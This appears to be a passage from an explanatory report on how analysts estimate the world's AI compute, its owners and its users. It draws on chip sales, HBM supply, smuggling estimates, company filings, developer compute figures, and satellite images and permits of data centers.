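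Some Chinese chip counts are public, though. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer listed in Shanghai, said in its annual report that it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. None of the American companies publishes figures this exact.

### Memory and packaging as a limit

Analysts can also estimate the total from the supply of components, because every finished AI chip needs memory and packaging. Epoch AI calculates how much of each component the chips in its sales estimates would have needed and compares this with the world's supply. In 2025, chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90 percent of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market, 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and 10 percent of its most advanced silicon wafers.

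This check is only partly independent, because the chip counts come from the sales model. It can rule out a large underestimate. If the true number of chips were 12 percent higher than the model's, and the other assumptions were right, the four companies would have used more HBM than existed. An overestimate is harder to catch, and one for a single company can easily go unnoticed. Amazon accounted for only about 6 percent of HBM, so overstating its chips by a factor of 1.8 would have raised the four companies' combined use from 90 to about 95 percent.

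The comparison is more useful for setting an upper limit on what other designers could have built. Epoch AI doesn't count Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi or the products of start-ups such as Cerebras, and believes they together make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute. Only a tenth of the memory was left over, so a large unknown producer would have had trouble getting enough of it, at least for chips of this type.

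The leftover HBM can also show what buyers are doing. In the last quarter of 2024, 36 percent of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, did not go into the four companies' chips. The share fell to 15 percent the next quarter. American restrictions on selling HBM to China took effect at the end of December 2024, and Chinese companies had reportedly been stockpiling it. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent them about 7 million stacks that month.

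### The world total

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute by the end of 2025, more than half of it in that year, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million in January 2026, when Nvidia had reported revenue only up to October.

If 2025 added 10 million H100-equivalents and sales in 2026 follow Epoch AI's trend of growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will reach about 45 million by the end of 2026. (The earlier projection of 33 million for November started from January's lower figure.) A count can quickly go out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about half the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

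These figures count chips sold, and fewer are running at any given moment. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, assuming that installation takes three months. The sales total also leaves out finished chips that haven't been sold, such as the roughly 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported Nvidia had in stock at the end of 2025. The total also doesn't subtract chips that have broken down or been thrown away, although most of the chips sold are too new for this to matter much.

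### From sales to owners

Working out who owns the chips requires further estimates. Ownership is easy to assign for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums, since the companies that designed them owned nearly all of them through 2025. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, because Nvidia tells investors that its biggest cloud customers provide about half of its data center revenue but doesn't give each company's share.

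Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates of how Nvidia's revenue divides among its customers and adjusts them to agree with Nvidia's statements. Those statements need interpretation, because for most of 2025 Nvidia gave a share for "large cloud service providers", which apparently left out Meta, and then switched to "hyperscalers", which included it. Epoch AI estimates the 2025 shares at about 21 percent for Microsoft, 13 percent for Meta, 9 percent each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 percent for Oracle.

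Capital spending provides a check on some of these numbers. Analysts put Meta's share at about 11 percent in 2024. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's total investment. That is implausible during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share. This check works less well for Amazon, which also invests in warehouses, and for Google, which spends heavily on its own chips.

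Large buyers get discounts, so their share of the chips is slightly higher than their share of the revenue. If buyers with a fraction h of the market pay a fraction d less than everyone else, they get (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as the market average. With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10 percent, the hyperscalers get 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than the market average.

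Two smaller owners are easier to measure. When the cloud operator CoreWeave prepared to sell shares, it disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. It later published only megawatts. Epoch AI used the earlier ratio of chips to power, adjusted for newer GPU models, to estimate that CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025. For xAI, Epoch AI used the estimated capacity of the company's data centers in Memphis.

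The results for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, are roughly:

| Owner | AI compute | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other | 3.36 | 17% |

The hyperscalers' share had been 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They own only about 60 percent of the compute from Nvidia chips, and the rest of their lead comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google is the largest owner, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of these. Assigning every TPU to Google will no longer be accurate for 2026, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom.

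Koopmanschap and Barten cite the same dataset but describe its H100-equivalents as chips. They write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Adding CoreWeave and xAI to the hyperscalers' 71 percent gives the same 15.7 million, but in H100-equivalents. Their figure for China confirms that this is the unit. They attribute 1.12 million chips to China, but Huawei alone produced about 1.25 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's chips come to about 0.71 million and Nvidia's legal sales to China to about 0.4 million. Together these nearly match the 1.12 million.

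The mistake can mislead readers about how much physical hardware is missing, because one million H100-equivalents could be a million H100s, or 400,000 Blackwells in far fewer racks.

### What the untraced part probably contains

About 4.5 million H100-equivalents, or 22 percent of the total, have no named owner. Epoch AI can attribute 1.12 million of them to Chinese companies, but not to specific ones. The other 3.36 million are a mixture, and Epoch AI knows of no complete breakdown.

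Smaller cloud operators may own most of it, and there are at least dozens of them. Larkfield would be one. Nvidia also gets about 15 percent of its data center revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects that national governments promote and companies usually own. It names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations. Many of these buyers are themselves smaller cloud operators. National laboratories hold some of AMD's chips, including the 44,500 in the El Capitan supercomputer.

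Some of the compute in Epoch AI's "Other" category has a known owner. Tesla, for example, disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, and Epoch AI includes them in "Other" only to keep its charts simple. Most untraced compute is probably in ordinary commercial use by companies that nobody has studied closely.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the unexplained remainder could include hidden facilities. At 3.36 million H100-equivalents, it would fill 67 clusters the size of Larkfield's. The remainder is hard to estimate because the world total is uncertain. If Epoch AI's total were 10 percent too low and its figures for the named owners were right, the remainder would be 2 million H100-equivalents larger.

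### Licenses, customs records and inspections

Governments have access to the documents behind many of these estimates. An application for a US export license identifies the buyer, intended user, product and quantity, and US law generally keeps this information confidential. Applications can also reveal production plans. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, exporters of H200s to China must show that the sale won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. But sales to most countries outside China and a few other American rivals don't need a license, so applications cover only a fraction of the trade.

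Customs declarations show agencies who sent a shipment, who receives it and what it is worth, while the public usually gets only monthly totals for broad categories of goods. According to World Trade Atlas, the international product codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors and personal computers.

The totals can still be informative when AI hardware dominates a trade route. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that, according to Taiwanese records, Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than the $4.88 billion it imported in all of 2024. The figures can't show whether the chips stayed in Malaysia.

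Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can help reveal smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the $3.2 billion gap as consistent with smuggling. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian officials, who enforce restrictions on these exports, but can declare the servers honestly in China, where selling them is legal. Differences in how the two countries classify goods could also explain part of the gap.

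Investigators outside government sometimes obtain records of individual shipments, but these cover much less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that works with public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

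Officials can also inspect shipments directly. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with AI chips, worth about $13 million, in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, awaiting shipment to another Asian country, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. They found almost as much in that one inspection as C4ADS had traced in three years of trade data. Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times that the United States had asked the country in 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported.

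An end-user check is a visit to confirm that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. Both governments and Nvidia make these visits. Nvidia counted about 86,000 GPUs at the sites of Megaspeed, a cloud operator in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved this. Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited reporting that smugglers who knew of an inspection in advance had passed off other servers as the ones they had already sent to China.

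None of these records shows how a chip is used after it arrives. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses American compute unless cloud operators must identify their customers.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), the most recent detailed study, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is 3 percent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

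Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. For the first, it added up known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, taken from indictments and news investigations, and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its middle assumption was that investigators discover a quarter of all smuggled chips, which would make the true number four times what they have found. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

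The second estimate starts from sales inside China, where journalists have interviewed dealers. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in 2024, probably between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each one sold, somewhere between about 200 and 12,000 a year. It then added chips for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

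The two results are similar, but both are fragile. The first depends on the detection rate, for which Epoch AI uses a range of 10 to 80 percent, drawing on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also depends on two cases that account for almost 90 percent of the compute on the list, and no court had ruled on either at the time of the estimate. One is the missing Megaspeed chips. In the other, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China.

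Other estimates are broadly similar. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. As part of its evidence, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. These two estimates and Epoch AI's are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for the dealers.

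The Malaysian trade gap is more independent evidence. $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Supermicro case. Malaysia is only one route, so a total of several hundred thousand is plausible, and the lowest estimates look doubtful.

Smuggled chips also help explain the untraced compute. Epoch AI assumes they came from sales to server makers and smaller cloud operators, not to the hyperscalers, so most would fall under "Other" in the ownership figures. At 660,000 H100-equivalents, they would make up a fifth of that category, and at the top of the range almost half.

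### Chips that report their own location

A chip could help reveal its own location. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key so that no other machine can answer for it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes a millisecond or less, the chip must be within 150 kilometers of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. The method could show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

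Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters would have to report any chip they learned had been diverted. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks but didn't require them.

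Such a rule would give the US government much better information about exported chips than occasional inspections do. It would add little to what the public knows, since the reports would go to exporters and officials. It would also miss most of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, 72 percent of what chip makers have sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and those chips never need an export license.

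## Company accounts and statements: who uses the compute

Chip sales figures can show that Microsoft or Google bought processors, but not which AI developer runs models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so it appears in those figures under their suppliers' names. Company accounts provide further evidence, because the developer records the rent as an expense and the cloud operator records it as revenue. Any company that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts.

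### What a listed company has to publish

Companies listed in the United States report every quarter, and several of the required items relate to compute. Capital spending is what the company paid for buildings and equipment. Notes on leases show the rent it owes, and purchase commitments show what it has promised to buy, including cloud services. A cloud operator also reports contracted future revenue, the value of services that customers have signed up for but not yet received. If one customer provides at least 10 percent of revenue, the company reports that customer's share, but often not its name.

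All of these figures are sums of money. No general accounting rule requires a company to count its chips, list its data centers or separate training from other work.

A company preparing to go public can first file confidentially, so officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) read its papers before the public does. OpenAI did this in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The public knows OpenAI's 2025 results only from a leak. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, recounts that OpenAI spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, and that almost half of the spending went to Microsoft.

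### What CoreWeave's customer list gives away

CoreWeave had revenue of about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. One unnamed customer provided 45 percent of it, a second provided 20 percent, and no other provided more than 10 percent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies the first as almost certainly Microsoft, which has long been CoreWeave's dominant customer, and the second as OpenAI.

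If that is right, OpenAI was paying CoreWeave about $1.6 billion a year. At an assumed price of $2 an hour each, that would rent about 90,000 H100-equivalents.

The same figures also put an upper bound on how much compute Meta could have been using. Meta's $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave ran to the end of 2031, which averages about $2.3 billion a year. But a customer below the 10 percent line was paying at most $800 million a year, about a third of that rate. Meta was therefore not yet paying for most of the contracted capacity, months after the deal became public.

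These numbers don't show which buildings or chips the customers used, or what they used them for. Even who used the compute is uncertain, because Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some compute from smaller clouds and then rents it out again. Some of Microsoft's 45 percent could also have been running OpenAI's work.

Larkfield, with its 50,000 H100s and single tenant, would report that one unnamed customer provided all of its revenue, about $880 million a year at $2 per H100 per hour. If it were privately owned, it would not have to publish that.

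Chip makers sometimes give clues about users as well. In its annual report for the year ending January 2026, Nvidia said that a meaningful amount of its revenue came indirectly from "one AI research and deployment company", which rented compute from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in almost the same words. Nvidia did not give the percentage of revenue.

### Campuses on someone else's books

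An AI developer's balance sheet can leave out a data center even when the developer uses all of it. In a typical joint venture, the developer and outside investors set up a separate company (often called a special purpose vehicle) to borrow money and build a campus. The vehicle owns the buildings and sometimes the chips, and the developer signs a lease. If the developer doesn't control the vehicle, its balance sheet shows only its investment and, once the lease begins, the rent it owes. Until then, the promised rent appears only in the notes to its accounts. Meta's Hyperion campus will be jointly owned in this way, according to Epoch AI.

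Anthropic plans to lease whole data centers under a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners will provide the land, power and buildings and run the sites. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, according to the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares (cited in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. A week earlier, Forlini had put the total at no more than $567 billion. The difference isn't necessarily new spending, because Anthropic had left the overall total blank in the first version and the two figures may cover different contracts. Neither figure can be converted into a number of chips, because some of the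 contracts last up to 20 years and some don't start until as late as 2031, when a dollar will buy a different amount of compute.

### Estimates for five developers

In September 2026, Epoch AI combined filings with leaks, news reports, analysts' estimates and its own data on individual sites to estimate how much compute five American developers were using. The estimates count chips that were installed and available to the developer, whether or not all of them were busy. These are the results for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

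| Developer | Median | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 | Google's chips, with a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 | Meta's chips, with a guess at the lab's share |
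| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 1.3 | Chips at its two Memphis sites |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million in operation at the time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that much of the rest runs smaller developers' language models, image and video generators, and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

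SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because its parent company has disclosed the number of chips at its main sites and, until May 2026, apparently kept them all for its own lab. The main doubt is whether part of a second batch of 110,000 chips was already running at the end of December. (The September announcement had a slightly lower median of 615,000.)

The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic cover slightly different things. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on hardware that OpenAI doesn't pay for, and Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total. Including it could raise that total by up to a quarter. Anthropic does pay when Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs Anthropic's models for their customers, so its total includes that compute.

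### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total power for each of several years. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by the company's chief financial officer, gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025.

Friar didn't specify whether these figures mean IT power or facility power. Epoch AI thinks IT power is 90 percent likely, partly because facility power would imply surprisingly few chips. If 1.9 gigawatts were facility power and the PUE were 1.3, the computers would get only about 1.46 gigawatts.

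The next step is to work out how much power each chip needs. An H100's share of its server draws 1,275 watts, and the share of a GB200, a Blackwell chip, draws 1,833. The model adds 14 percent for computing equipment outside the servers. A GB200 uses more power than an H100 but is 2.53 times as fast, so the answer depends heavily on the mix:

| Chips in the fleet | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Total at 1.9 GW |
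|---|---|---|---|
| Only H100s | 1,453 W | 688 | 1.31 million |
| Only GB200s | 2,090 W | 1,210 | 2.30 million |
| Estimated mix | about 1,710 W | 945 | 1.80 million |

OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips. The model assumes that the mix OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales that year, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. This gives about three Hopper chips, such as the H100, for every two Blackwells. The full model also allows for chips older than Hopper and for errors in the power figure, which lowers the median to 1.74 million.

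The same method puts OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years, but its compute grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more work per watt. The 2023 figure is less certain because a rounded 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25.

The second method is to divide a company's annual rate of spending at the end of the year by the price of running one H100-equivalent for a year (8,760 hours). For Anthropic at the end of 2024, a rate of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 an hour give about 209,000 H100-equivalents. For OpenAI, reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 leads to an estimate of 1.64 million at the end of that year, close to the result from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000.

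Spending became a worse guide to compute in 2026 because rental prices rose. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. Long-term contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025, so applying those prices to this deal would overestimate the number of chips threefold.

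Anthropic's accounts have the same problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter. The data provider Sacra reports that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times this expense, which implies that the expense was about $9.9 billion. But Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that $5 billion of that quarter's compute came from short-term deals, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. Anthropic's compute therefore probably grew by less than its spending, which rose 77 percent from the second quarter to the third.

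### Why Google's and Meta's labs are harder to measure

OpenAI is an AI developer, so its total compute bill shows what one AI lab spends on compute. Google and Meta publish accounts for much larger businesses and don't have to report how much compute their AI labs use. Epoch AI starts with the chips Google has in operation, equivalent to about 3.42 million H100s, and estimates DeepMind's share in two parts.

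Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but it isn't clear whether this meant half of the power, the money or the speed. The cloud half serves outside renters such as Anthropic, but also businesses that use DeepMind's Gemini models. The model gives DeepMind 35 percent of it, with a range of 20 to 61 percent. The internal half also serves search, advertising and other products, and DeepMind gets 57 percent, with a range of 40 to 81. The result is:

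3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which it describes as primarily shared AI research and development. OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D that year, so DeepMind's research effort was probably of similar size. But the Alphabet figure also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and Google's own chips are much cheaper to run than rented Nvidia chips. Epoch AI treats the figure as only weak evidence that DeepMind had around 1 million H100-equivalents for research.

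Meta told investors in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, not to generative AI. This doesn't establish how much of its AI spending would go to generative AI. Suppose 70 percent of all capital spending was on AI and 51 percent was on the core business. The 30 percent not spent on AI could all belong to the core business, which would leave 21 percent for the core business's AI systems, such as those that recommend posts and advertisements. Generative AI would then get the other 49 percent, or 70 percent of the AI spending. Its share could also be much lower, because "most" can mean any share above half.

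Analysts' guesses for the AI lab's share of Meta's compute in 2025 cluster around half. Epoch AI uses a range of 33 to 80 percent, which it calls "pretty rough". Better chip counts would improve these estimates only a little as long as Meta doesn't disclose how it divides the chips.

### Training, experiments and serving users

Laws with a FLOP threshold usually apply to the training of a single model, so knowing a developer's total compute isn't enough to enforce them. Ordinary company accounts at most separate cost of revenue, which includes the cost of serving paying customers, from research and development, which includes training and experiments.

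OpenAI split its 2025 compute spending roughly evenly between R&D and serving users, with about $8 billion going to R&D. The R&D share was higher in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI.

SpaceX disclosed part of such a split in its prospectus. In 2025, its expense for "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by $1.44 billion in R&D and by $412 million in cost of revenue. R&D's 78 percent share of the combined increase is not a reliable measure of how much of xAI's new compute went to research. The two lines exclude depreciation of SpaceX's own GPUs, which it reported separately and which rose by $1.67 billion, and its AI business also includes the social network X.

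R&D compute includes more than training. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of the models it released. A developer may try many small versions of an idea before it trains a large model.

Even a good estimate of R&D compute puts only a loose limit on the size of a training run. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent of peak speed, these chips could perform 10^27 FLOP, about the amount used to train GPT-6 Astra, in 16 days. Over a year, they could complete 22 runs of that size, or none if OpenAI used them all for small experiments, and the cost would be about the same.

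Company accounts rarely show individual training runs, because the cost of each one is included in the total R&D expense for the quarter. Details of particular runs usually come from technical publications and announcements. Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s and Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000. It had also announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training such models, so anyone who assumed that Behemoth used the whole cluster would have put the number of chips at about three times the actual figure.

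### How far to trust statements to investors

Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement in a prospectus, so companies have a strong reason to report past spending correctly. However, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Rijo points out that the third-quarter figures were also unaudited.

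OpenAI published its power figures in a company blog post, not in a filing. Friar used them to argue that revenue rises with compute and that more compute would have brought in more customers, an argument that suits a company that needs to raise money for data centers. The estimate from spending supports the power figures, because it relies on press reports instead of Friar's numbers and comes within 6 percent. But its 90 percent interval runs from 1.14 to 2.41 million H100-equivalents, so if OpenAI had overstated its power by 25 percent, this check would probably not have caught it.

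The main figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Other evidence doesn't suggest that the memo understates Anthropic's capacity, though OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's, whereas the memo puts its power capacity at about 74 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total of more than a million for Anthropic is plausible.

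Statements about the future deserve less trust, even when they are sincere. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that the company's lab would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but nobody can check this without knowing whom Meta counts as a researcher. OpenAI committed in January 2025 to "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, and announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed that goal. A company can secure capacity by contract long before anyone installs a chip. At the end of 2025, four months before the announcement, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in operation.

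## Satellite images and building permits

Unlike a contract for computing capacity, construction is physically visible. Anyone can buy satellite images of a building site, and in much of the United States anyone can also read its permits. Epoch AI combines the two in its AI Data Centers database, which covered 96 sites in early December 2026. Most of its figures for power and chips start from equipment visible outdoors, so their reliability depends on how Epoch gets from that equipment to the figures.

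### Finding a site

Epoch AI's researchers usually start their search for data centers by reading company announcements, news, social media posts and other organizations' databases. They look at satellite images once they have a lead. For example, a *New York Times* article alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi.

Sometimes the researchers have only a county to go on. In Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. If images aren't enough, they use AI tools to search public documents for an address.

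While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers also came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. But a method that follows published leads will probably miss a data center that nobody has written about.

Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, and share a hardware owner or an operator. It doesn't require a network between them, so a site in the database may hold several separate clusters.

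### Recognizing the equipment

From above, a data center looks a lot like a warehouse. Cooling equipment is the best way to tell them apart, because AI chips produce so much heat that most operators have to put large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. The units look like boxes with fans on top. At the Stargate campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, each unit has 24 fans, which identifies it as an air-cooled chiller.

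Backup generators stand in rows along the walls and have no fans on top. A substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid, usually looks like a gray slab covered with metal frames and cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse rather than a data center.

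Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 meters, enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Recognizing equipment requires a resolution of about 50 centimeters, and counting the fans on a chiller requires 30 centimeters or less. Recent images this sharp cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### Dating the construction

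A series of images shows when builders cleared the land, finished the roof and installed the cooling equipment. When the computers start working is harder to determine. For the first building at a Google site in Nebraska, Epoch AI assumed that they started six months after the roof was complete.

Small details in satellite images can help show whether a data center is operating. In an image of Abilene from September 2025, many cars were neatly parked beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Epoch AI concluded that only Building 1 was fully operational. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI describes looking for colored smears on the cooling fans of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. Many satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan shows up as a smear. Water vapor above a cooling tower is another sign of operation.

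Running fans don't prove that every rack is full, and a building can look finished well before it is in use. The first building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin looked complete in January 2026, but the company said the building became operational on April 16.

### Reading the permits

Data centers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site at peak power, so the generators' total capacity can be a good estimate of the power the site will draw. But the estimate can also be far too low, because some operators back up only part of their load. Epoch AI finds that partial backup is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers.

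Permit applications often include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Gas turbines also need an air permit. Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects, found in permit documents that the Abilene data center's on-site gas turbines had an initial capacity of 360 megawatts. A separate state filing gave the expected completion date of four data halls in Building 2. Epoch AI used that date as the building's starting date after checking that it was consistent with satellite images.

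An owner may change the plan described in a permit. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, workers at Fairwater had regraded part of the land by May 2026 for a new design that puts nine buildings there. Photographs can reveal such changes. Where the land is still empty, permits can show what the owner intends to build.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. It then applies two formulas:

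IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting also give off inside the building. Peak PUE is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. It is usually a little higher than ordinary PUE, which is averaged over time, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

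For example, a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives about 30 megawatts per tower, or 210.5 megawatts in total.

Epoch AI could check this number against a permit, which gives the towers' combined capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

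144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The model was off by less than 1 percent.

The next step, estimating IT and facility power, is less certain because the cooling overhead is known only to be between 1 and the peak PUE, which is 1.2 for Google. Assuming an overhead of 1.1 gives an IT power of 191 megawatts and a facility power of 230 megawatts.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each building, less than half of what the cooling equipment implies. The page doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare cooling, or part of the building may hold ordinary servers, which Epoch AI tries to leave out of its figures. In either case, the permit confirms the cooling towers' capacity but not how much heat the AI chips produce.

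### From megawatts to chips

If a company discloses the number of chips, Epoch AI can calculate the IT power directly, which it considers more reliable than counting fans. Usually it has to work in the other direction:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

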